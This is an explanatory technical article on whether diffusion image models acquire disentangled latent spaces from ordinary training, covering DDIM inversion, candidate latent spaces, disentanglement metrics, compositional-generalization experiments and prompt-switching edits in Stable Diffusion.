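# Whether diffusion models learn disentangled latent spaces without fine-tuning

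## What is a disentangled latent space, and where would a diffusion model have one?

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion and many other well-known image generators of the 2020s work this way. A latent space is any set of internal variables that determines the generated image, or that someone can use to change it. It is disentangled if a user can change one attribute, such as age, smile or wall colour, without changing the others, using a control that works on many images. Since about 2022, researchers have asked whether diffusion models acquire such a space from ordinary training, or whether later additions produce the separation. The best-known experiments used small models without text input, or Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

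Researchers hoped to find disentangled latent spaces in diffusion models because of their experience with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion. A GAN computes a whole picture from one compact vector (512 numbers in the well-known StyleGAN), and researchers had found directions in that vector's space that each changed a single attribute, with no retraining. *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this contrast between GANs and diffusion models. A diffusion model has no single compact vector, but several of its internal quantities could serve as its latent space.

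### Adding noise and predicting it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later models build on. Training takes a real image x_0 and mixes random noise into it. The timestep t says how much: at t = 0 the image is clean, and at t = T (they used T = 1000) hardly anything of it remains. One formula gives the noisy image at any timestep directly:

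x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is an array of normally distributed random numbers, the same size as the image, and ᾱ_t is a number, set in advance for each timestep, that shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t grows. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the factor √ᾱ_t in front of the image falls to about 0.006 by the last timestep.

The network receives a noisy image x_t and its timestep t, and predicts the noise ε that was added. This noise prediction is written ε(x_t, t), or ε(x_t, t, c) if the network also receives a condition c such as a prompt. Each training step picks an image, a timestep and some noise at random, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε(x_t, t)‖², which has no term for attributes such as age or smiles.

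The noise prediction also carries information about which images are likely. Many clean images could have produced the same x_t, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the noise over all of them. Subtracting that average moves x_t towards noisy images that are more probable. For a perfectly trained network,

∇ log p(x_t) = − ε(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The left side is the gradient field, or score, which gives the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy image rises fastest. Gradient fields matter for disentanglement because they can be added together. By Bayes' rule, the field for images with some property f is the ordinary field plus the term ∇ log p(f | x_t), which points towards images that show f more clearly. If a model's field could be split into one such term per attribute, each term would control one attribute. *DisDiff* (Yang, Wang and colleagues,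 2023) starts from this idea.

### Generating an image, and running the generator backwards

The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh randomness at every step, so the same starting noise can end in quite different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the randomness without retraining anything. Their sampler, DDIM, first uses the noise prediction to estimate the clean image, x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t. It then puts the predicted noise back at a lower level s:

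x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε(x_t, t)

The sampler adds no new noise, so the starting noise x_T determines the final image. It can also skip most timesteps, because s need not be the next noise level down. Song and colleagues found that sampling from the same x_T with 20 steps and with 1000 steps often produced images with the same high-level features and small differences in detail.

Editing a real photograph requires the reverse trip, from the picture to a noise that regenerates it. DDIM inversion runs the formula the other way:

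x_t ≈ √ᾱ_t · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(x_s, s)

with x̂_0 now computed from x_s. The sign is ≈ because an exact inverse would need the noise prediction at x_t, the very thing the step is trying to find, and the prediction at x_s has to stand in for it. Small steps make the substitution harmless. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs, Song and colleagues measured a reconstruction error (mean squared error per value, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1000.

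Most editing experiments use about 50 steps and a much larger model, so some apparent side effects of an edit may be inversion error. Wu and colleagues guard against this by recording the error at each step and adding it back, which makes the unedited reconstruction exact. Researchers are still trying to improve inversion, for example in *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) and *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026).

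### How the prompt gets in

In a text-to-image model a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The image network takes in the embedding through cross-attention layers, which compute

softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

The network derives Q from its image features, with one row per location, and derives K and V from the text embedding; d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. For each location, the softmax converts the matches with each word into weights that sum to 1, and the location receives a mixture of information from the words in those proportions. The same prompt therefore affects different parts of the picture differently, which gives some reason to hope that "smile" will affect mostly the mouth. However, in CLIP's encoder each word's vector depends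 on the words before it, so the vector does not represent one attribute in isolation.

Prompts on their own have a rather weak grip on the image, and nearly all text-to-image systems strengthen them with classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They train the network both with and without the condition and combine the two predictions:

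ε̃ = ε(x_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary conditional prediction; larger values reduce variety but improve quality and the match to the prompt. The bracketed difference between the two noise predictions equals −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(c | x_t), which is the Bayes term from above with the prompt in place of the property. It therefore isolates what the prompt contributes for this picture at this timestep.

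### Layout first, detail last

Ho and colleagues tracked the network's estimate of the clean image during generation and found that large-scale features appeared first and details last. They also took a model trained on 256×256 celebrity faces and, at various timesteps t, generated several images from the same x_t. These images shared only broad features when t was high, but everything except fine detail when t was low.

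The noising formula explains the order. Heavy noise hides fine texture, but a broad shape covers many pixels and remains detectable when individual pixels do not. Working on texture is therefore useful only at low t. Much of that late work is invisible. In their CIFAR-10 model, more than half of the information needed to store an image exactly described distortions too small to see.

Changing the condition only after the layout has settled mostly preserves the layout, which gives a crude form of separation without fine-tuning. But an attribute that alters outlines must be introduced early, when much else can still change. *NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) applies its edits from t = 0.5T as a rule of thumb, but had to start earlier, between 0.9T and 0.8T, for eyeglasses. When Ho et al. (2020) blended pairs of faces at t = 500, pose, skin tone, hairstyle, expression and background varied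 smoothly, but eyewear did not. That may be the same effect, though glasses are either present or absent, which would be enough to prevent a smooth blend.

### Six places to look

The initial noise x_T is the closest formal counterpart of a GAN's latent vector, since a deterministic sampler such as DDIM turns each x_T into exactly one picture. In that sense x_T encodes the picture, and Song and colleagues call it an informative encoding. They could blend two starting noises and get a plausible sequence of pictures in between. Ho and colleagues also correctly note that x_T shares almost no information with the training image it came from, because noising an image to t = T erases it.

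Such a blend changes everything at once, so it shows that the space is smooth but not whether it has separate controls. The space is also large. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which run the diffusion on a compressed version of the picture, each point in it consists of 64×64×4, or 16,384, numbers. If the sampler is random, x_T alone does not determine the image, so Wu and De la Torre (2022), in *Unifying Diffusion Models' Latent Space, with Applications to CycleDiffusion and Guidance*, also count the noise of every step as part of the code. For a 32×32 colour image and 1000 steps, that code has about three million numbers.

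Another candidate is the noisy image x_t at some intermediate timestep. Wu and De la Torre say that a diffusion model's latent code is usually defined as the whole sequence of these images. They dislike this definition because the sequence's distribution depends on the data, whereas a GAN's code is plain Gaussian noise. However, visible attributes first take shape in x_t. Ho and colleagues report that samples generated from the same x_t share high-level attributes such as pose and eyewear.

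Another candidate is h-space, the activations at the narrowest layer, or bottleneck, of the U-Net. A U-Net is an image network that shrinks its feature maps to a small grid and then expands them again. The bottleneck activations are its most compact summary of the picture, which makes h-space the candidate most like a GAN's latent vector. However, the network computes new bottleneck activations at every timestep. Newer image models that replace the U-Net with a transformer generally have no bottleneck.

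A fourth candidate is the outputs of the attention layers, which exist at many depths and resolutions and link words in the prompt to places in the image. Wu and De la Torre mention contemporary work in which researchers fixed both the random seed and the cross-attention maps, and could then change the prompt with minimal change to the picture.

Only text-to-image models have a text embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, it consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Its advantage over the image-side candidates is that it does not depend on the picture, so a user can apply the same change to another picture without adjustment, though whether it has the same effect there has to be tested. A user can also supply a different embedding at each timestep, which gives control over both the wording and its timing.

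The last candidate is the difference between two noise predictions, such as the bracketed term in the guidance formula. These differences have the same shape as the image, and several can be scaled and added together. Dalva and Yanardag do this with learned vectors in place of prompts.

These six spaces are not independent. A new text embedding changes the attention outputs, which change the bottleneck activations, and all of these changes affect the noise prediction. But a control that looks disentangled in one space need not look disentangled in another, so the claim that diffusion models have a disentangled latent space means little unless we know which space, model and timesteps it refers to.

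### Two tests

Wu and colleagues propose that a well-disentangled model should have two properties. The first is that a user can modify one aspect of an image without changing the others. If the prompt goes from "a photo of person" to "a photo of person with smile", the expression should change but the person's identity should not. The second is that settings found on one image should work on similar images, so settings that add a smile to one face should also add one to faces of other genders and races.

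Only passing both tests, isolation and transfer, supports a claim about how the model has organised its variables, because each is easy to pass without the other. A retoucher can change one attribute of a single photograph and leave everything else intact, but that doesn't show that the photograph has a latent space. A control that makes every face both smile and look ten years older transfers very well but doesn't isolate the smile.

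A weakness of the isolation test is that someone must decide what counts as one attribute. Grey hair, for example, is arguably part of ageing or a side effect of it. Researchers avoid this problem in datasets they build from known factors, because each factor is a setting in the program that drew the images, but the problem remains for photographs of people.

### What the measures catch and what they miss

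Shapes3D is a typical synthetic dataset. Its images show simple 3D scenes that vary in object colour, object shape, scale, orientation, wall colour and floor colour. The dataset includes the ground-truth value of each factor for every image, and two of the common disentanglement measures depend on these values.

To compute the FactorVAE score, the experimenter fixes one factor, such as object colour, and collects images that share the same colour but differ in the other factors. An encoder turns each image into a list of variables, and the experimenter finds the variable that changes least across the batch, relative to its normal spread. A simple voting rule guesses the fixed factor from that variable's position in the list, and the score is the share of correct guesses. The rule uses only that variable, so traces of object colour in five other variables don't lower the score.

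DCI is stricter on this point. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and Yang and colleagues report the disentanglement part. The experimenter trains a predictor to recover the factors from the variables and measures how much each variable contributes to each prediction. A variable scores high if it helps predict one factor and low if it helps predict several. The result depends on the choice of predictor and on any processing beforehand. DisDiff's representation has a whole vector per factor, so Yang and colleagues compressed it by principal component analysis before scoring. The two measures can disagree widely. In their comparison on Cars3D, a set of rendered car models, an older autoencoder method also called FactorVAE gets 0.906 on the FactorVAE score and 0.161 on DCI.

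TAD (total AUROC difference) is used for real photographs with yes-or-no labels, in practice the CelebA set of celebrity faces. For each label, such as "smiling", it measures how well each single variable detects the label and takes the gap between the best detector and the runner-up. The score is the sum of these gaps over all labels that at least one variable detects well. A large gap means that no other variable tracks the attribute nearly as well. TAD does not penalize a variable for also responding to something else, so one variable that tracks both beards and gender can raise the score twice. Attributes without a label do not affect the score.

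The remaining two measures are computed on edited pictures. LPIPS passes the original and edited images through a pre-trained vision network and measures the distance between their activations, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Lower is better, because a well-isolated edit should leave most of the picture unchanged. But LPIPS doesn't account for which change the user wanted, so an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score, and one that correctly turns an adult into a child gets a poor score.

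CLIP re-scoring rates each image for a handful of attributes before and after an edit. The edited attribute's score should rise, and the others should hardly change. This comes closest to the isolation test as stated, but it has two gaps. It covers only the attributes somebody thought to list, which usually don't include a person's identity. Also, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use CLIP's text encoder, so if CLIP ties two attributes together, the generator may well do the same, and the scores may not reveal it.

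The metrics FactorVAE, DCI and TAD all need an encoder that turns a picture into a short list of variables, which a plain text-to-image model doesn't have. Studies of frozen Stable Diffusion therefore rely on LPIPS, CLIP and human raters, while studies of small models on purpose-built datasets report FactorVAE and DCI. There is no way to convert one kind of result into the other.

### What "without fine-tuning" leaves room for

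Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of the pre-trained model. A model whose weights don't change is frozen, even if researchers train a small component alongside it. These components vary widely, and we can order the main methods by what researchers trained.

| What researchers train | Where the main methods stand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Changing the prompt partway through generation: Wu and colleagues, first experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
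| About 50 mixing weights | Blending two prompts, with one weight per sampling step: Wu and colleagues, full method, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Direction vectors | NoiseCLR, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| An auxiliary network | DisDiff, with an encoder and a decoder beside an unconditional model; an early h-space method, with a network that produces the shift |
| An adapter, on paired images | DEADiff (2024), for style and content |
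| The model's own weights | DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the model for each edit |
| A new model from scratch | The diffusion autoencoder, which trains an image encoder together with the generator |

Taken literally, "without fine-tuning" rules out only the last two rows. The other rows differ greatly in how much of the separation could have come from what was added to the model. Fifty numbers are too few to store what a smile looks like, so if 50 numbers are enough to add a smile, the knowledge was already in Stable Diffusion. (Wu and colleagues report using 1.2% as many parameters as the h-space method.) By contrast, an encoder and a decoder with their own training objective could learn a separation that the frozen model never had.

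The methods differ in how much supervision they use as well as in how many weights they train. Wu and colleagues chose their 50 weights by minimising two losses. One uses CLIP to check that the image changed in the way the text did, and the other uses a second vision network to penalise drift in content. Both networks supply outside knowledge of what should change and what should stay the same. NoiseCLR trains more weights but uses less supervision, with no prompts and only about 100 unlabelled images per domain. Training an adapter on paired images uses the most supervision, because the choice of pairs already specifies which attributes to separate.

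Success near the top of the table is therefore the best evidence that ordinary training produced the separation, while failure there is much weaker evidence that it didn't. If a prompt swap changes a person's identity along with the smile, that rules out one control in one of the six spaces, and a cleaner control may exist where nobody has looked.

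## Does ordinary training give a diffusion model a reason to separate factors?

The training loss measures only how accurately the model predicts noise, so the model will learn separate controls for size and colour only if they improve that prediction or result from how researchers set up the problem. For models trained only on images, there is a well-known reason to expect neither.

### The same pictures from mixed controls

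Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee a separated representation. If two or more independent factors determine every image in a dataset, infinitely many one-to-one functions can mix those factors so that each output depends on all of them, without changing their joint distribution. A generator could take the mixed variables as inputs, undo the mixing internally and produce the same images, equally often, as a generator that takes the original factors. Nobody who sees only the images can tell which generator made them, and a representation that separates the inputs of one generator mixes the inputs of the other.

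Take pictures of a ball that vary only in size s and colour c (from blue to red), where s and c are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

a = (s + c)/√2  and  b = (c − s)/√2

Suppose a generator draws a ball from two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, s for size and c for colour. Then a = (c + s)/√2 and b = (c − s)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A second generator can take a and b, compute s = (a − b)/√2 and c = (a + b)/√2, and draw the ball. Its pictures will have the same distribution as the first generator's, but raising a by √2 raises both s and c by 1, so the ball gets both bigger and redder.

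This rotation is a fairly mild kind of mixing, because raising a by 1/√2 and lowering b by the same amount still changes only the size of every ball. A user who found that direction could use it to control size. The mixing is worse if we turn each point (s, c) by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The distribution is still the same Gaussian, but the direction that changes only size now differs from picture to picture, so no single direction would work on many images.

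The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that favours one arrangement, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges, and a learning method's built-in assumptions may happen to suit that structure. Any method that finds factors without labels, DisDiff included, depends on some such assumption. To test the assumptions in use at the time, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, models that learn an encoder and a decoder together, using six methods and seven datasets with known factors. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the models that had separated the factors well without using labels.

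### What the fixed noising process settles

An autoencoder learns both to encode and to decode pictures, so it can settle on any of the equivalent arrangements of its latent space. A diffusion model learns only to reverse a noising process that has no trainable parameters, so the data alone determine how the noisy images x_t are distributed at every timestep. That distribution determines the gradient field, which determines the path a deterministic sampler takes from noise to image. Given enough data, a large enough network and successful training, each image therefore has exactly one noise code x_T. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced this argument as "uniquely identifiable encoding". Unique encoding removes the rotation ambiguity, because rotating the noise before generation would change the pictures, and training would not teach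 the network to compensate.

Experiments support the argument. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures on CIFAR-10. Given the same starting noise and a deterministic sampler, the models produced nearly identical pictures. This held both for training sets so small that the models memorised them and for sets large enough that the pictures were new. The GANs and variational autoencoders they tested did not show this similarity.

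But a unique code doesn't necessarily separate the factors. The ball pictures are the same whether we describe them by s and c or by a and b, so a diffusion model trained on them learns the same noise code in both cases. The pictures don't indicate that people have words for size and colour but not for a and b. The code depends on the statistics of the pixels, and for Gaussian data we can work out exactly how.

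Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*, worked this case out. Suppose the data have mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ. The principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. Adding noise to Gaussian data gives Gaussian data with the same principal components, so each component can be treated separately. If the data have variance λ along a component, and continuous time t runs from 0 (clean) to infinity (pure noise), the variance at time t is

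v(t) = 1 + e^(−2t) · (λ − 1)

The sampler's path along that component obeys dx/dt = −(1 − 1/v(t)) · x, and the solution is x(t) = x(0) · √(v(t)/λ). As t grows, v(t) approaches 1 and the value approaches x(0)/√λ. Encoding thus divides each component by its standard deviation, and generation multiplies it back:

x_0 = Σ^(1/2) x_T

The natural axes of this map are the principal components of the data. Suppose each "image" of the ball is two numbers, size and colour, both with variance 1, and that larger balls now tend to be redder, with a correlation of 0.6. The principal components are then the directions of a and b from the rotation example, with variances 1.6 and 0.4. Computing Σ^(1/2) shows that raising the first noise coordinate by 1 makes the ball 0.95 larger and 0.32 redder. If size and colour were uncorrelated, it would change only the size. Real images consist of pixels, and there is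 no general reason for a principal component of pixel values to match an attribute such as age or smile.

Real images are not Gaussian, and their noise-to-image map is far from linear, so the formula is a guide at best. Khrulkov and colleagues noticed that the map for Gaussian data is also the optimal transport map, which turns data into noise while moving points by the smallest total squared distance, and conjectured that this holds much more widely. It held to machine precision in 300 randomly generated distributions with two, three or seven dimensions, but other mathematicians have found a counterexample to the exact general claim.

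If the conjecture is roughly right, images that share a noise code should resemble each other in pixels. Khrulkov and colleagues trained separate models on cats, dogs and wild animals and started all three from the same noise. The resulting animals usually shared pose and texture. An ImageNet model given the same noise for the labels "rooster" and "pizza" produced images with matching textures. The noise code evidently contains some information that transfers across categories. But the experiments tested only whole codes and did not look for a part of the code that controls only pose.

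The uniqueness argument covers the noise code and the noise prediction but not h-space or the attention outputs, because two networks can compute the same prediction from different activations. Factors could be better separated in those spaces than in the noise, but only experiments on trained models can settle this. *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which diffusion models can learn separated representations. In its experiments, which included image colourisation and voice conversion, adding a regularisation term to training consistently improved the separation, so ordinary training had not fully separated the factors.

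### Captions as weak labels

Locatello's theorem applies to a learner trained only on images, whereas a text-to-image model trains on images with captions. Captions distinguish the two generators. The word "large" occurs with high values of s whatever the colour, and "red" occurs with high values of c whatever the size, while no common word occurs with high values of a. Captions also help the network predict noise, because it can better separate a large red ball from the noise when the caption mentions the ball. Ordinary training thus gives a text-to-image model a direct reason to represent the attributes that people mention.

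Ordinary training gives a diffusion model less reason to represent factors separately. A network could learn "large red", "large blue" and "small red" as three unrelated cases and still fit its training data well. Researchers test for this by leaving one combination out of training and then asking the model for it. A model that can draw a small blue ball after seeing only the other three combinations must have reused what it learned about "small" and "blue".

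Captions are also weak labels. They leave out most of what is in a picture, tend to omit the obvious, and reduce an exact hue to a word like "red". Researchers can degrade labels in each of these ways in controlled experiments to test the effect.

### Leaving combinations out

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small U-Net diffusion models from scratch on pictures of simple shapes. Shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue) gave eight classes. The model received three binary labels instead of a caption, so text-encoder errors could not affect the results. In the basic design, the model trained on four classes: large red circles, and the three classes that differ from them in one factor. Classifiers then estimated the probability that each factor in a generated picture was correct, and the score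 was the product of the three probabilities.

The model learned to produce all four missing classes. It mastered the training classes first, then the classes one change away from them at around epoch 20, and then the small blue triangle, which is two changes away, at around epoch 40. The last ability appeared suddenly, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to the way accuracies on separate factors multiply. A model that gets each of three factors right 80% of the time, independently, gets all three right only about 51% of the time, so the combined score stays low until the slowest factor, here colour, improves.

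A small change to the training set stopped the model from separating size from shape. Okawa and colleagues trained a model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. Every value of every factor was present, but the only small objects were triangles. When they requested small circles, the model drew small triangles. It had learned "small triangle" as a single concept. Further training of the weights with large blue triangles added to the data did not fix the error, and adding small circles made the model forget other things it had learned.

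On CelebA face photographs, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the factors, most of the combinations missing from the training data again appeared in order of their distance from it. Not all of them reached full accuracy in the training time available. The model learned to produce men more slowly, and men are the minority in CelebA.

### Separated inside, but out of reach of the prompt

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied what determines which factor a model learns first. They trained diffusion models on 32×32 pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, and held out the small blue ones. The model learned colour faster when they increased the contrast between red and blue, and size faster when they increased the difference between large and small. We should expect this from a squared-error loss over pixels, because a factor that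 changes the picture more contributes more to the error. It also suggests that models learn subtle attributes, which alter few pixels, more slowly. Early in training, when prompted for a small blue circle, the model produced something close to one of the training classes, with the stronger factor right and the weaker one wrong.

Park and colleagues then tried three ways of getting small blue circles from the same partly trained models. When they gave the models the correct labels, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. They also tried adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as "blue" in the network's activations, and exaggerating the colour in the label. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. The models could therefore vary size and colour independently before the correct labels could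 make them do it.

In a test with CelebA, the training data contained no women with hats. After 2 million steps, the model still drew women without hats when the researchers used labels to request hats, but it drew women with hats when they changed its internal representation.

The same researchers imitated incomplete captions. They trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in a growing share of the red-triangle prompts. With nothing hidden, the model drew blue triangles correctly on request. As the share grew, the triangles came out purple and finally red, because "triangle" had come to imply red. The researchers compare this to strawberries, which captions seldom describe as red. A large image generator that they tried drew a red one for "yellow strawberry". Some separation survived even with half the prompts masked, since exaggerating the colour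 label gave 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, repeated this kind of experiment with a diffusion transformer in place of a U-Net. When the model received the exact value of every factor during training, it produced all the held-out combinations. Reducing the values to two categories made the results less stable. Dropping each factor from the label 10% of the time usually made some held-out combinations fail, and doing both gave the worst results. The models failed even with complete labels at generation time, and text prompts gave the same pattern. Real captions are coarse and omit far more than one factor in ten. Large models partly compensate through the variety of their training data, which toy experiments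 lack.

Farid and colleagues also found that diffusion models did much better on held-out combinations than MaskGIT, a transformer that predicts image pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the improvement in MaskGIT's results came from replacing its categorical loss with a continuous one, and a diffusion loss added a little more. The researchers can only speculate about the reason, but the result suggests that the advantage comes from predicting continuous quantities rather than from removing noise itself.

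### Looking at the activations

These studies judge separation by the generated images, but Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also examined the network's activations in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*. They trained a U-Net diffusion model on 32×32 images of a single blurred spot, labeled with the spot's horizontal and vertical position. To make the geometry easy to test, they joined opposite edges of the image so that each coordinate runs in a circle. If the network represents the two coordinates separately, its activations should form a torus in four dimensions, with each coordinate's circle in its own plane. If it mixes them, an ordinary doughnut shape in three dimensions would be enough to encode both.

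The two coordinates occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, as separation requires. But different values of the same coordinate were also nearly perpendicular, as if each position were its own category. The activations took up about seven dimensions instead of four. The model had separated the factors without forming a smooth scale within each one, and a user would need both to adjust a factor by moving along a direction.

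Liang and colleagues then switched to images with one vertical and one horizontal stripe and held out every image in which either position lay between 13 and 19. When only the horizontal position fell in that band, the model got the vertical one right and the horizontal one wrong, and vice versa. When they added images of single stripes at all positions to the training set, the model placed both stripes correctly throughout the held-out region. A model trained only on single stripes failed, usually drawing one stripe instead of two. The model needed training images that covered the full range of each factor and at least a few that combined the factors. With such a training set, the number of examples needed to reach 60% accuracy on spots grew in proportion to the image's width, rather than to the square of the width as it did without the single stripes.

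An earlier version of the work was more pessimistic. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) gave a model ten times finer data for horizontal than for vertical positions and expected it to learn the horizontal position better. The quality of the two representations rose and fell together, and the model was generally more accurate on the vertical position. They took this as a sign of a mixed representation. Learning speed is less direct evidence than the later geometric test, because two separate representations can improve together if they depend on shared layers.

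### Adding up gradient fields

If training has separated two concepts, adding their gradient fields should also combine them. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that this works when the concepts meet a condition called factorized conditionals, roughly that each concept controls its own part of the picture independently of the rest. When this condition doesn't hold, the method can fail badly. In one experiment, adding the fields for nine distributions, each of which placed an object at a particular location, often produced pictures with no objects.

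Even when the condition holds, a trained network may not achieve what is mathematically possible. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) tested this on two-dimensional Gaussian data, for which the exact gradient field is known. Learned models combined concepts well within the range of their training data. Outside that range, adding the exact fields still worked, with an error of about 0.12 in one typical setting, while adding the learned fields gave errors above 2. The failure in that setting therefore came from the network's estimates of the fields, which are unreliable where it had no training data.

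## Can a frozen text-to-image model change one attribute through its prompt alone?

Training on captions encourages a text-to-image model to represent the attributes that people name. An easy way to test whether it represents them separately is to add one attribute to the prompt and see what else in the picture changes. Wu and colleagues did this in December 2022 with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### The same noise, two prompts

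In one experiment, a deterministic sampler generated a portrait from the prompt "a photo of person" in 50 steps. It then started again from the same noise x_T with the prompt "a photo of person with smile", so only the prompt could cause a difference between the two pictures.

Switching from the neutral prompt to the smile prompt for all 50 steps made the model draw a different person. Using the neutral prompt for the first 15 steps and the smile prompt for the remaining 35 (t up to 0.7T) made it draw the same person with a smile. The researchers trained nothing, so the frozen model must already have been able to add a smile to that face without replacing it. They report the same pattern for other objects and styles.

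Switching the prompt late works because the model forms the layout before the details. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 50 steps and dropped the prompt partway. They used CLIP to compare the results with images made with the prompt throughout, on a scale where 1 means identical. Dropping the prompt for the last 20 steps gave a similarity of 0.996, for the last 30 steps 0.971, and for the last 40 steps 0.838. Most of the prompt's contribution was in place after about 20 steps.

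If Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaves similarly, the smile prompt, which took over after step 15, had only a few steps in which it could change much, enough to alter an expression but not to replace a face. However, CLIP similarity is a coarse measure and may miss a change as small as the shape of a mouth.

The best moment to switch prompts depends on the attribute. Wu and colleagues found that 0.8T worked for giving a church red brick walls, while a Renaissance style needed 0.9T. This fits *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026), in which global changes such as "in the snow" or "in black and white" emerged earlier in generation than small local ones. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that when the two prompts produce very different pictures, switching too early removes nearly everything from the old prompt, and switching too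 late adds too little of the new one.

Someone therefore has to search for the right switching point, which weakens the experiment as evidence. A person who tries several and keeps the one that preserves the face is supplying the knowledge that the face should stay the same. The model can change the attribute while preserving the face, but it doesn't do so by default.

### Replacing the switch with 50 weights

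Wu and colleagues automated the search. Let c⁽⁰⁾ be the text embedding of the neutral prompt and c⁽¹⁾ the embedding of the prompt with the attribute. At each step, their method gives the frozen model a mixture of the two:

c_t = λ_t · c⁽¹⁾ + (1 − λ_t) · c⁽⁰⁾

A weight of 0 gives the neutral prompt and a weight of 1 gives the prompt with the attribute, so the abrupt switch is a special case. The mixture equals c⁽⁰⁾ + λ_t · (c⁽¹⁾ − c⁽⁰⁾). The method therefore moves along one fixed direction in text-embedding space, the difference between the two prompt embeddings, and λ_t sets how far it moves at each step. It trains only these weights, which number 50 for 50 steps.

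To choose the weights, they generate a neutral image X⁽⁰⁾ and a mixed-prompt image X⁽λ⁾ from the same noise and minimise

L_clip + β · ‖h(X⁽⁰⁾) − h(X⁽λ⁾)‖₁

L_clip, a directional CLIP loss, is low when the images and the prompts change in the same direction in CLIP's embedding space. The other term, a perceptual loss, rises with any change in h, the activations of the image-recognition network VGG-16. The constant β balances the two terms. It is higher for people (0.05) than for scenes (0.03) because viewers notice a changed identity more readily than a changed tree.

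The perceptual loss explicitly rewards separation, but it can only select among images the frozen model already produces as the embedding moves along one line. The starting values matter too. For images of people, the weights start at 0 for t ≥ 0.8T and at 1 for lower t, which is already a late prompt switch, so the optimisation refines a schedule that the researchers had found by hand.

For a real photograph, the researchers also correct the inversion error. If x̂_1, …, x̂_T are the noisy images that DDIM inversion produces, the correction at each step is

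E_t = x̂_(t−1) − (the sampler's step from x̂_t with the neutral prompt)

The edit keeps every E_t fixed and changes only the embeddings, so inversion error can't be mistaken for a side effect of the new prompt. A final 20 steps of "re-diffusion" improve the picture's quality but can introduce small changes of their own.

### Do the weights work on other pictures?

To test transfer, Wu and colleagues applied weights learned on one set of images, unchanged, to new images of the same kind of object, and the same edit appeared. This worked for many attributes, from painting styles to facial expressions, and failed mostly for small objects.

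They also learned weights separately on three different images and compared the results. The cosine similarity between the sets of weights was 0.88 to 0.94 for "smile" and 0.63 to 0.79 for "tanned", where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Some of this agreement was there before training, since every run began from the same starting values. Weights learned on five images preserved a person's identity, including details such as a beard, better than weights learned on one, so weights from a single image are partly specific to that image.

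The smile comes from the difference between two prompts, which is the same for every photograph. The 50 weights carry only the timing from one picture to another. A fixed text direction with a fixed schedule is still a control that works on many images, as the definition of disentanglement requires. But Wu and colleagues show the transfer with example pictures and give no success rate, so we don't know how often it fails.

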